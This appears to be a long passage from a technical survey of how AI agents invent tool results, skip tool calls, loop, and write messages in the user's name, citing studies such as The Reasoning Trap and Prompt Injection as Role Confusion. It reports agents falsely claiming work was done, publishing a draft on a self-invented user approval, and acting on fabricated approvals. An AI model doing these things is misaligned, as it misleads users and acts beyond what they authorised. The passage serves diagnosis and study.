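Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask at an earlier stage, when the model learns from recorded examples. They used 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which terminal output made up about 45 percent of the tokens. After the same reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the mask solved 7.2 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6 percent for the version trained with it. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse without the mask on a single attempt (11.0 against 12.3 percent), but solved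 more tasks when given 16 tries at each (27.0 against 23.6 percent).

The experiments removed the mask in different ways, which may explain why these results seem to contradict *Search-R1*. Without the mask, *Search-R1* applied the reward-based update to the retrieved text, which can make that text more or less likely. The terminal experiments used ordinary prediction, which always trains the model toward the real output. Terminal output also depends more closely on the agent's own command than a Wikipedia passage does. Ordinary prediction most clearly teaches a model to write tool results, and in these experiments it often made the agents better.

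There appears to be no published test of whether training on tool output makes overruns more common. Zhang and colleagues state that deployed agents never generate observations, but this is their assumption about how the software runs the model, not a measurement. Such training clearly makes a model better at continuing an invented result once it has begun one. Whether it also makes the model more likely to begin one depends on the probability of the stop token, which neither study reports.

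The harness in *ECHO* would have hidden many overruns. During training, it ran the first command in the model's output, so text after that command would not necessarily have affected the task. Output length is weak evidence of overruns, since a model that often ran on into invented terminal sessions should have written more per turn. The average number of tokens per task divided by the average number of turns fell from about 1,800 to 1,500 for Qwen3-8B and from about 2,300 to 1,800 for Qwen3-14B, but rose from about 530 to 920 for the third model. Longer reasoning could also explain that rise.

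Too much training on tool output causes problems. Shrivastava and colleagues used a λ of 0.05 and found that at 0.2 some agents began taking actions that produced easily predicted output but accomplished nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on terminal output alone and another on commands first and then on output alone. Neither model solved any tasks. The models may have written terminal output where a command belonged, or they may have lost the ability to format commands correctly, and the success rates are consistent with both explanations.

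A developer can also use separate models for the agent and for simulating its tools. *ObsSpec* (2026) speeds up agent training by having a world model predict tool output. The world model has its own weights, and a mask restricts its training to that output. The mask includes the marker that closes a tool result, so that the world model learns to stop there. The agent's weights never receive this training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes another dedicated simulator, which reasons before it writes each result. When it simulates a search engine, it has the answer that the agent is looking for, but leaves it out of the results if the agent's query is unrelated. A model can evidently fabricate sophisticated search results, so a realistic result is poor evidence that a search took place.

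### Imitating the conversation so far

The probability of stopping also varies between conversations, even though the weights stay the same. A model can continue patterns in its context, which lets it pick up the ReAct format from a few examples but can also lead it to stop in the wrong place.

Anthropic describes a case in which the model stops too early. If a developer's program adds text after a tool result in the same message, such as "Here's the result" after a calculator's answer, Claude may end its turn with an empty reply of two or three tokens. Anthropic says this happens because the history now shows the user speaking after every tool result, so Claude ends its turn to let the user speak. The company advises developers to send tool results with nothing after them. Sending the empty reply back to Claude does not help, but adding a new user message such as "Please continue" may.

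This is the reverse of an overrun, and it suggests that the layout of earlier turns can greatly change the probability of stopping. If so, we can infer that a history in which tool results directly follow calls inside the assistant's own messages should make the model less likely to stop after a call. Anthropic gives no figures for the early stops, so its explanation is a developer's account of its own model, not a published experiment.

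In the second case, the model imitated a record of tool use. TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, an article by the software founder Avi Cavale, describes a programming agent that ran in long sessions. To save space, the system compressed completed steps into short summaries. After a while, the agent began to report work it had not done. When asked to close issue 377 in a project's bug list, it replied that the issue was closed, but it had called no tool and the issue was still open.

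The developers suspected that the model could no longer tell what it had done from what it had only described. They added a line to each summary to list the tools that had run. The model then began to write these lines itself, still without calling the tools. The system compressed those replies too, so the false records entered the history alongside the real ones and served as further examples. The learning that the article describes is learning from context, with no mention of retraining.

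The false reports came before the markers, so the markers can't have started the problem, as Cavale claims they did. The summaries are a more likely origin. They described finished work but left out the calls that produced it, so a model that continued the pattern would describe finished work without making a call. The markers probably made the false reports more convincing and harder for the system to catch.

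The account's best evidence is that the same model used its tools correctly in short or fresh sessions. But the long sessions differed in length as well as in their compressed history, and some users suspect that long conversations cause trouble on their own. No one reran the same session at the same length with only the markers removed. The false reports also may not have been overruns, because the model may have ended its turn normally after writing them. As in an overrun, though, the model wrote something only the software should write.

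The article's remedy is to record tool use in the structured part of the conversation, where the harness can check whether a tool ran. This protects the harness's record, but the model still receives that record as tokens and can imitate it. An ordinary overrun can lead to the same feedback. If the harness saves an invented tool result in the history, the model makes its next prediction from a conversation in which a result followed a call without a stop. This is one reason to expect misses to cluster in particular sessions, and to be wary of the calculation that treats 500 boundaries as independent.

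## Reasoning that imagines a tool's answer instead of calling the tool

A reasoning model often writes out what it expects a tool to return before calling it. This is usually useful, since a guess can help the model choose between tools or notice a strange result. But the model can also treat the guess as the result and answer the user without calling the tool.

Reasoning text is a likely place for a model to imagine a tool's answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, often without interruption from outside the model, so the model has many chances to state a guess as fact. A gpt-oss model, for example, may write several reasoning messages in a row before it produces a token that halts generation. Training also includes the model's own guesses about tool results, even when a loss mask excludes the real results.

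### How a guess becomes a result

In this made-up version of the Mumbai lookup, the model names the right tool but never calls it. Bold again marks the model's own text.

> {user} What is the weather in Mumbai? {end} {reasoning} **This needs current data, so get_weather is the right tool. In July the service should show about 28°C with rain. The service shows 28°C with rain, so an umbrella is worth mentioning. {end} {assistant} It is 28°C and raining in Mumbai, so take an umbrella. {stop}**

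In its reasoning, the model writes that a tool "should show" a result, then writes that the tool "shows" it, without making a call in between. The first statement is a reasonable guess, but the second is an invented tool result. The harness finds no call in the output, so it delivers the answer.

Imagining a tool's answer counts as an overrun only if the model wrote a call first. Some formats let a model call a tool in the middle of its reasoning, and a model that writes such a call and then continues into a result has overrun in the ordinary way. The model in the trace above wrote no call and ended its turn where the format required, so it did not overrun.

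Guessing is useful, so developers can't simply train models not to do it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) found that simulating a program's execution helps a model reason about code, particularly where running the code is expensive or impossible. Models can also revise their guesses. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator that reasons before it writes each tool result, is an extreme case. Its developers counted 1,347 uses of "Wait!" to re-examine a prediction across 129 stretches of reasoning.

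More reasoning does not always improve the predictions, though. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' claims against a known simulated world, compared Claude models with and without extended thinking. Thinking cut Sonnet 4.6's errors in reading the scene from 2.8 to 1.1 percent, but raised its errors on questions about cause and effect from 19.7 to 24.0 percent. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that causal questions require simulating events forward, and that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

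For some tasks, a guess cannot replace a tool call. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers let two reasoning models solve a step by running code, then told them they could no longer run any. The working program and its output stayed in the conversation. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, then got 0.4 percent of answers right, and further revision did not help.

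### A shell command that never ran

A user on Google's developer forum describes what looks like a real case in *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*. The user had built an application that let a Gemini model run commands on a Windows computer and logged every tool interaction. When the user asked for the calculator, the log showed the command and the calculator opened. For commands that involved longer strings or a database, the model's reasoning described the command, but the log showed nothing. The model then told the user the work was done.

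The log is good evidence that no command ran, so the reported success was invented, but it is weaker evidence of why none ran. Commands full of quotation marks are harder to encode correctly, and the software might have dropped a malformed call before logging it. The user believes the model skipped the call, but the post does not include the raw API response, which could show whether it did. The model version is also uncertain. The post names Gemini 1.5, but Google replied that it no longer supported that version and asked whether newer ones had the same problem.

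The post also quotes the model's explanation that it was "hallucinating the execution and result" without triggering the call. This is weak evidence, because the user had spent several rounds showing the model logs with the commands missing. The conversation already contained the conclusion, so a plausible continuation would agree with it whether or not the explanation was right.

Another forum thread, *Gemini 3 pro fast ruminating after was asked one simple question*, shows how unreliable such explanations can be. After receiving an error that the tool notify_user did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it must have hallucinated the tool. A few lines later, it noted earlier successful calls to notify_user in the history and wrote that the user had probably disabled the tool by turning off a planning mode.

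*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined the internal states of reasoning models and found signs of a decision about tool use before the reasoning began. If so, the visible reasoning may partly justify a choice the model has already made, and an explanation given later is even further removed from what produced that choice.

*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a bug report from September, describes a similar gap between plan and action. According to the report, if the prompt contains reflective first-person text, Gemini 3.8 Flash describes a tool call as worthwhile and then doesn't make it. The user who filed it says Gemini 3.5 Flash did not have this problem. However, the test script has the model fill in a structured form and provides no actual tools, so it tests whether the model chooses to act, not whether it can complete a native tool call.

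### Deliberation that never reaches the call

Other users report models that keep deliberating and never act, so the user gets no answer rather than one based on an invented result.

The longest published example is *Hallucination in Antigravity code generation*, a log from Google's programming tool Antigravity. The user asked whether a login link could be limited to one browser tab and wanted a text explanation with no code changes. The model had an answer almost immediately. It then wrote "Sending" repeatedly, following each with another check, and at one point wrote that, as an AI, it output things rather than sending them.

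Judging by the log, the model may have had difficulty because it was unsure how to reply to the user. According to the instructions it quoted, only the notify_user tool could reach the user during a task, and notify_user messages should be short. But the user had asked for text, and the model was unsure whether it was still in a task. It settled on notify_user and twice wrote out the full arguments in its reasoning, then produced dozens of empty pairs of tool tags with the word "Action" between them. The post does not name the model.

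The Gemini 3 Pro thread about notify_user involves much the same problem. The user asked which 3D model format to download. Gemini had the answer but no longer had its usual way of replying, so its reasoning went over printing the answer with a shell command or writing it to a new file, until the user stopped it after a few minutes.

In both cases the model wrote in ordinary words that it was finished. *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks* describes the same thing on a larger scale, with "Done", "Outputting…" and "End thought" repeated for hundreds of lines. Words like these do not end the reasoning, and the model can apparently keep writing them without writing the marker that does.

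The software may be partly responsible. In *Gemini 3 Pro unable to call MCP tools*, the model found the tool for looking up a GitHub username but never called it, while Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet managed the same request. The call required one set of arguments to be encoded as a string inside another, and someone replying in the thread attributed the deadlock to this awkward format. In *[Bug] Thinking process hangs indefinitely / No response generated*, Google's staff attributed one such hang to "internal processing errors" and recommended a restart. One user found that Gemini 3.1 still looped but stopped on its own after five or six rounds, according to *[Bug] Gemini 3 Pro*, and another reported loops with Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these threads establishes a cause.

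Research on mathematical reasoning offers a possible mechanism. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, considered a model that learns from examples in which the next step is either progress, with probability 1 − p, or a repetition, with probability p. If the model can't tell which of n possible steps forward is the right one, the best it can do is to give each of them a probability of

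(1 − p) / n

while the repetition keeps its probability of p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each step forward gets 0.14 and the repetition gets 0.3. Software that always picks the most likely option will then repeat every time, even though 70 percent of the training examples moved on. "Wait" is an easy thing to write after almost any sentence, whereas the right way to reply in Antigravity depended on several conflicting rules.

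In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Models usually began repeating statements when they reached an impasse. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition, and the models repeated their ideas before they repeated their exact wording. The Antigravity log closely matches this pattern. But neither study involved tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on looped this way on only 0.29 percent of the problems, compared with 44.86 percent for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The mechanism is a plausible explanation for the Gemini reports, but no one has tested it on them.

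### Rewards that do not favor the call

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to call a tool. If the reward depends only on the final answer, as in *Search-R1*, a correct guess earns as much as a correct lookup. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) identifies a further problem in GRPO, a common training method that has a model attempt each question several times. GRPO scores attempt i by its advantage,

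Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group and s is the spread of the rewards. An attempt becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Two call a tool and fail, while three of the other six reach the right answer by reasoning alone. The average reward is 0.375, so the attempts that called the tool have a negative advantage and training makes the call less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the model's behavior. In both cases, training doesn't reinforce tool use in a model that starts out using the tool badly, so the model could learn to rely on its reasoning instead. However, the study tracked how often models called tools, not whether they invented results.

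### *The Reasoning Trap*

The most direct attempt to find out whether stronger reasoning causes false tool use comes from Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, which the researchers published in revised form at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, asks for things that the model cannot do with the tools it has. It uses 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark, with two requests for each:

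- In the no-tool task, the user names a tool, for example by asking the model to use get_restaurant_address to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. The model has no tools at all.
- In the distractor task, the user describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a tool for adjusting vehicle routes when the job is to run a DNA analysis script.

The right response in both tasks is to say that the necessary tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a hallucination if the tested model called or claimed to have the missing tool, tried to create one, used the distractor, or simply answered the question.

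In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required several tools. They used the same data and reward to train two versions, one that reasoned before it acted and one that called tools directly. On the no-tool task, the hallucination rate of the version that reasoned rose from 34.8 to 90.2 percent, while the other version's reached 41.4 percent. The researchers also compared existing models with their reasoning counterparts, and the reasoning model had the higher rate in every case.

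| Model | Change | No-tool task (%) | Distractor task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool training without reasoning | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool training with reasoning | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
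| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Thinking version | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Thinking version | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-671B | V3 compared with R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | Thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The effect is consistent, but its size varies greatly. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B is one of the cleanest comparisons because the weights stay the same, and it added only about four hallucinations in 296 requests on the no-tool task. In the distractor task, only the prompt for reasoning models told them to think first and then call functions, so the wording could explain some of the difference there.

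Another possible reason for part of the gap in the main experiment is that the version that reasoned learned much more about using tools. Reasoning helped it learn the training tasks, raising its reward from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the version without reasoning. It still followed instructions about as well in general, with its score on one test falling only from 62.4 to 59.8.

Training on mathematics alone had a similar effect. When the researchers trained the same Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that involve no tools, hallucinations rose on both tasks as training continued. The paper plots this rise but does not tabulate it. This is probably the study's most interesting result, because the model cannot have learned the habit by imitating tool calls in the training data.

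To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues measured how much training had changed the model's internal representations. For a set of inputs, each layer of the model produces a matrix of activations X, and K = XXᵀ records how similar every pair of inputs looks at that layer. If L is the same record after training, the measure is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how strongly two such records depend on each other. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities has not changed. After the mathematics training, it stayed above 0.9 for math problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. The researchers conclude that reasoning training disrupts the parts of the model that handle tools.

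An appendix to the paper weakens this conclusion. In the model trained on tool tasks, which hallucinated far more often than the original Qwen2.5, the representations of tool requests changed about as much as those of math problems, with values of about 0.86 to 0.88 in the early layers. In a second analysis, the activations correlated fairly weakly with whether a response was correct or hallucinated. The best signal came from the late layers, where a simple classifier was right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

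Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Telling the trained model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2 to 87.5 percent but barely changed the distractor rate, perhaps partly because the distractor was a tool the model had been given. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses (direct preference optimization) lowered the two rates to 55.8 and 71.4 percent, but it also cut the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable, but tests of two methods on one model are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

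### What the hallucination rates count

*The Reasoning Trap* counts both invented tool results and calls to the wrong tool in a single hallucination rate, and it did not measure missed stops. Its published examples include both behaviors. When asked for the address of the Blue Elephant restaurant, the original Qwen2.5 model wrote that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The model trained on mathematics also invented a tool result, with an address in "Anytown". When another request called for a new deadline on a project timeline, the math-trained model called the vehicle-route tool with the timeline's name as the route. This was the wrong tool, but the model wrote a proper call and did not invent a result.

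The rates may even be inversely related to how often models imagine results. A model that imagines a result has called a tool too rarely, while many failures on this benchmark come from calling tools too readily. The Qwen2.5 model that learned to reason before using tools also improved from 13.6 to 23.5 percent on a separate test of ordinary tool use, so it might well be less likely than before to skip a call when the right tool is available.

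Other studies suggest that reasoning often helps in that situation. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that always required a tool, and compared how often they recognized the need without calling a tool with how often they called one without recognizing the need. The two rates differed by 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and by 1.96 for its thinking version. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that thinking models used a code interpreter on 49.7 percent more math problems than other models did. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. A model without reasoning falsely reported success on 33.0 percent of tasks, compared with 21.7 percent for a reasoning model.

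But reasoning can also lead a model to skip a tool call that it would otherwise make. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking on did a computation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, while the same model with thinking off called the code tool. In another case, the model concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to access it.

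Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this preference in about 4,000 recorded attempts to fix software. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own predictions instead of feedback. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. One pattern that raised the score resembles an overrun. The agent writes several actions at once, each assuming that the one before it succeeded.

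The tool format appeared to matter at least as much as the reasoning. With native function calling, OpenAI's o1 scored 1.05 instead of 2.43 and fixed 47.7 percent of the problems instead of 29.1 percent. Giving o1 more room to reason also lowered its score slightly. These are old models, and native function calling helped much less on another benchmark, so the exact figures probably do not apply to current systems. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that long reasoning is harmful in itself.

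No 2026 study appears to directly measure how often models invent tool results in their reasoning text. The nearest work examines the output that follows the reasoning. Gurram, for example, measures fabricated tool use in final answers. *ToolFailBench* (2026) describes a run in which glm-4-9b made no tool calls, but several of its answers credited a tool by name and gave plausible values. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a model announces a call in its reasoning and then omits it, but uses this to compare the habits of different models.

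Such cases are hard to count, partly because some providers do not release the reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues, for example, had to judge o1 by its visible actions. A count would also have to separate invented results from legitimate guesses, and in the Mumbai trace the only difference was between "should show" and "shows".

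## Invented messages and results, and why the model acts on them

Invented text in the conversation affects the model's next prediction just as any other text does. The model can base an answer on a temperature it made up, or carry out an instruction that no one gave. The harm depends largely on whether the harness deletes the text, saves it, or lets the model act on it.

### An invented result saved next to the real one

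MiroFish is a program that writes reports from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relationships between them. A bug report from April 2026 describes a fault in the ReAct loop that writes each section, in a setup that used Claude Opus 4.6. The model would call a tool and then, in the same response, write invented data inside tool-result tags. The harness ran the tool but saved the model's whole response, including the invented data, before adding the real result, and later steps drew on both.

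The Mumbai lookup would look like this after the same fault, again with the model's own text in bold:

> {user} What is the weather in Mumbai? {end} {assistant} **get_weather(city: Mumbai) Result: 28°C, light rain {stop}** {tool} 31°C, humid {end} {assistant}

The model now has to write an answer from a conversation that contains two readings. The tool ran and its result arrived, so a check that every call has a result would pass.

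Two different temperatures plainly contradict each other, but in a report based on a knowledge graph, the invented text may not contradict the real results. Suppose the graph returns a company's founding date and the invented block contains a quote from its director. The two are compatible, so a model that summarizes everything it has will probably use both. According to the bug report, the finished reports could contain plausible entities, quotes and statistics with no basis in the graph, and a reader could detect them only by checking against the graph's list of entities. Even that check would miss an invented quote attributed to a real person. The invented block can also influence the next search, because the model writes each query from the same conversation and might, for example, look up the director.

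As with other overruns, the fix is to discard any text after the call before saving the response. The bug report also includes a line telling the model to say when it lacks the data for a claim. This is sensible but would not help much on its own, because the conversation already appears to contain the data. A session that began before the fix would keep its invented blocks until someone removed them or started a new session.

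### Messages in the user's name

An invented tool result gives the model false information, while an invented user message can give it instructions. Most published cases involve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had let Claude Code and similar agents work without permission prompts since about June 2025. In the first case, he asked for a local preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. The agent found five real errors. It then wrote a message saying that they were all intentional and should stay, and asking for the article to be deployed, and it published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, the agent replied "no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

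In the other case, which was harmless, the agent had been unable to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether it should try the missing routes again. It then answered its own question as Dwyer. The reply said that this was enough and that Dwyer was pleased they had got past a captcha. It also picked out an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg and said Dwyer would check the other routes on Skyscanner by hand.

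Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in April with examples from other people, in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a machine with an expensive AI chip, and attributed the instruction to the user. Another agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to save its changes to the project's history, and treated its own question as the user's approval. This second example, which a user called nathell shared, differs slightly from the others because the agent did not invent an answer.

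Also in April, Edward James Young reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that the "Human:" messages appeared between checks while Claude Code was monitoring training runs, with no prompt from anyone. This happened with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A commenter on the post described a case from late March in which the agent had offered to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment, followed by a reply that accepted both offers and specified a new default setting for the file. The agent had read one file by the time the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed the reply. The agent answered that the message had appeared to come from the user but wasn't theirs, and that it would disregard it.

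One agent insisted that the user had written the message, while another agreed that the user had not. Neither answer is good evidence of what happened. The second agent had just received the user's denial and would naturally agree with it. The first, Dwyer's agent, is a little more informative because it contradicted its user. It evidently still treated the message as Dwyer's when it looked back at the conversation, but it would have done so whether the message was labeled incorrectly or the agent misread a correct label.

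### The dispute over the cause

Dwyer at first thought that the harness, Claude Code, was labeling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why the model was so confident about who had said what. Dwyer later added that several readers doubted this because people had reported similar behavior with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website.

The wording of the flight message also counts against the original theory. Reasoning text usually restates the request and plans the next step, and doesn't normally thank anyone or promise to check a website by hand. A harness can repeat or relabel text, but it cannot compose a chatty reply about air fares, so a model almost certainly wrote the message in the user's voice. The harness could conceivably have asked a model to suggest a reply for Dwyer and then submitted it by mistake, but there is no evidence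 of this. Mislabeled reasoning fits nathell's case better, because there the agent's own question counted as an approval.

The invented message could have carried either the assistant's label or the user's when the model acted on it, and both would look the same on the screen. If a model writes the special token that opens a user's turn, the software should normally stop generating. But a model can also write "Human:" as ordinary text, which a list of stop tokens does not catch. The text may then stay inside the assistant's message, where the model later treats it as the user's, or the harness may parse it as a real message and save it under the user role.

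The clearest evidence comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because its staff could examine a user's requests. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user running Opus 4.7 reported that the agent offered options A, B and C, then received a reply in Chinese, "I choose B", that the user had not sent. The message was headed "Human:" and included a date, a time zone and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's words, and the agent responded to it as if it were real.

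Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Its software sometimes wrongly told the model that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue. The model also copied tags from its prompt into its output, and because the software did not mark them as plain text, they could look like a real user message. Together, the faults produced a loop that consumed some of the user's quota. The staff advised stopping the agent and opening a new chat if the loop recurred, which makes sense if text already in the conversation was keeping it going. They later wrote that the false interruption notices had become much less common, but they were still tracking the fake user messages.

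This case therefore involved faults in both the harness and the model, and fixing one did not fix the other. It occurred in Cursor, so it does not show which fault Dwyer encountered in Claude Code.

Another report, *Cursor Responds to Ghost Messages Which Were Never Sent* (2026), gives more reason to suspect the software. Starting in April, the agent often behaved as though the user had sent a blank message or told it to carry out a plan. This happened with Sonnet 4.6, two versions of Opus, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2. A fault in Cursor is the simplest explanation because the problem appeared with several models in the same program, and the blank messages make this explanation more likely. Still, the models could share a weakness, and the user reported no comparison with the same models in other programs.

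There is better evidence that a model can write the user's turn without help from a coding agent. In *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, a user ran an older Google model through Google's API and a chat interface called Open-WebUI. The user asked questions about a document without supplying it. Gemini answered them all, then wrote a further message in which the user promised to provide the text, and then provided it. In two later examples, it finished a set of Spanish exercises by praising the correct answers. Another user saw the same problem and found that telling the model to write only its own responses helped somewhat. None of these users had a coding agent that could have turned the model's reasoning into user messages. However, the examples do not show a model following instructions it had invented, since nothing in the chat depended on the invented messages.

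Commenters on Young's post suggested two reasons why Claude might do this. One suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages, which happens if the loss mask does not exclude them. Another thought that Claude had garbled the role markers and continued as if it were inside the user's turn. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither commenter had access to the training data or the raw tokens.

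### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic does not appear to have published a full explanation, but the Claude Code release notes list two relevant changes. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notices from other programs) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where the agent asks for approval less often, such a message could approve an action that was waiting for the user. The fix reclassified these messages as task notifications and stopped them from approving actions.

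This confirms that Claude Code could mistake software for a person. That alone does not explain Dwyer's cases, because a scheduled task delivers text someone wrote in advance, not a new opinion about flights.

The July change is closer to the reported behavior. Anthropic added an explicit statement to background task notifications that no human input has occurred, so that the agent would not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The phrase suggests that Anthropic had seen agents act on approvals that no one gave, and that these approvals were connected with the arrival of notifications.

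That connection fits the commenter's case from March, where a notice about a background agent came directly before the invented reply. Plausibly, the agent asked its question and correctly ended its turn, then the background task finished and the harness ran the model again to report this. The conversation then contained an unanswered question and a new message that was not an answer. A reply from the user was a likely continuation, so the model wrote one. Monitoring loops would create the same opportunity at every check, because the harness keeps running the model while the user is away.

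If this is right, the model in March stopped at the end of its turn and produced the invented message at the start of the next one. That next turn was an overrun if it should have ended before the invented reply, which is hard to say when the format allows the agent to continue working after a notification.

The June fix also offers stronger protection than the July change, because it works in the software and holds whatever the model writes. The July change adds a sentence to the conversation, which the model can still ignore.

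A related problem is that developers have often had to put automatic messages under the user role, where Claude also receives its tool results. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes an alternative in which the developer's program adds a message under the system role partway through a conversation. Anthropic released this feature with Opus 4.8 on May 28, according to its *Claude Platform* (2026). Anthropic introduced it to let developers add instructions without losing the savings from cached text, not to prevent invented messages. It could still help, because a program's notice would no longer share a role with the user's words. Reports of invented text continued with Opus 4.8, and *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) lists one that includes an invented user instruction.

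Another Claude Code fault from the spring was a different problem from invented messages, but it shows that a harness can alter a model's behavior without leaving an obvious trace, which is a reason for caution about diagnosing any of these cases from the screen. Anthropic found that its software had been dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools, which could easily be mistaken for weaknesses of the model. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions.

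### Long conversations

Many users suspect the problem starts when a conversation gets long. Dwyer noted a pattern of cases near the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Some programmers call this the "Dumb Zone".

Long conversations would produce more reports even if length had no effect on the model, because a small chance of failure at each turn adds up, as it does with missed stops. Most users who encountered the problem would therefore do so in a long session and might reasonably blame its length. Showing that length matters would require comparing the failure rate per turn early and late in many sessions, and the reports don't include those figures.

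Session length could still matter, because a long session contains more notifications, more summaries and possibly earlier invented messages for the model to imitate. But not every case requires a long session. The Cursor user who reported ghost messages had also suspected long chats, until the problem occurred after a single message. The model in that case responded to a blank message, which the software may well have sent, so the case is weaker evidence about messages that a model composes itself.

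### How a model represents who is speaking

If the harness kept every label correct and the invented message remained in the assistant's text, the model would have had to mistake its own words for the user's. A study of how models represent roles internally makes such a mistake more plausible.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built what they call role probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. For each token, a role probe estimates the probability that the model is representing it as system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool text. A linear classifier of this kind typically has the form

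P(k | hₜ) = exp(wₖ · hₜ + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · hₜ + bⱼ)

where hₜ is the list of activations at token t, and wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant that the probe learns for role k. The sum in the denominator runs over all five roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. Because the probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, it cannot do much analysis of its own. It can find a role only if the model already represents that role in a fairly simple way.

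If such a probe were trained on ordinary conversations, it could learn to recognize writing style and ignore the role markers, because users tend to ask questions and reasoning tends to contain analysis. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each passage of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of the five roles in turn. The words were identical in every version, so the probe had to rely on the markers' effect on the activations. They trained on 1,250 sequences per model.

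The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The conversation contained a user's questions and the model's reasoning and answers. They measured the average probability that the probe assigned to "reasoning" across the tokens of the reasoning text, then changed only the markers and measured it again.

| Markers in the conversation | Reasoning text scored as reasoning |
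|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| User markers around everything | 85% |

The first result shows that the probe worked on real dialogue, which was not in its training data. The user's questions and the assistant's answers scored only 3 and 5 percent as reasoning. The score for the reasoning text hardly changed when the researchers removed the role markers, or when they labeled everything as the user's. If the model's internal representation of role had depended on the markers, the score should have fallen sharply in the first case and further in the second. Ye and colleagues conclude that a role marker and a characteristic style affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

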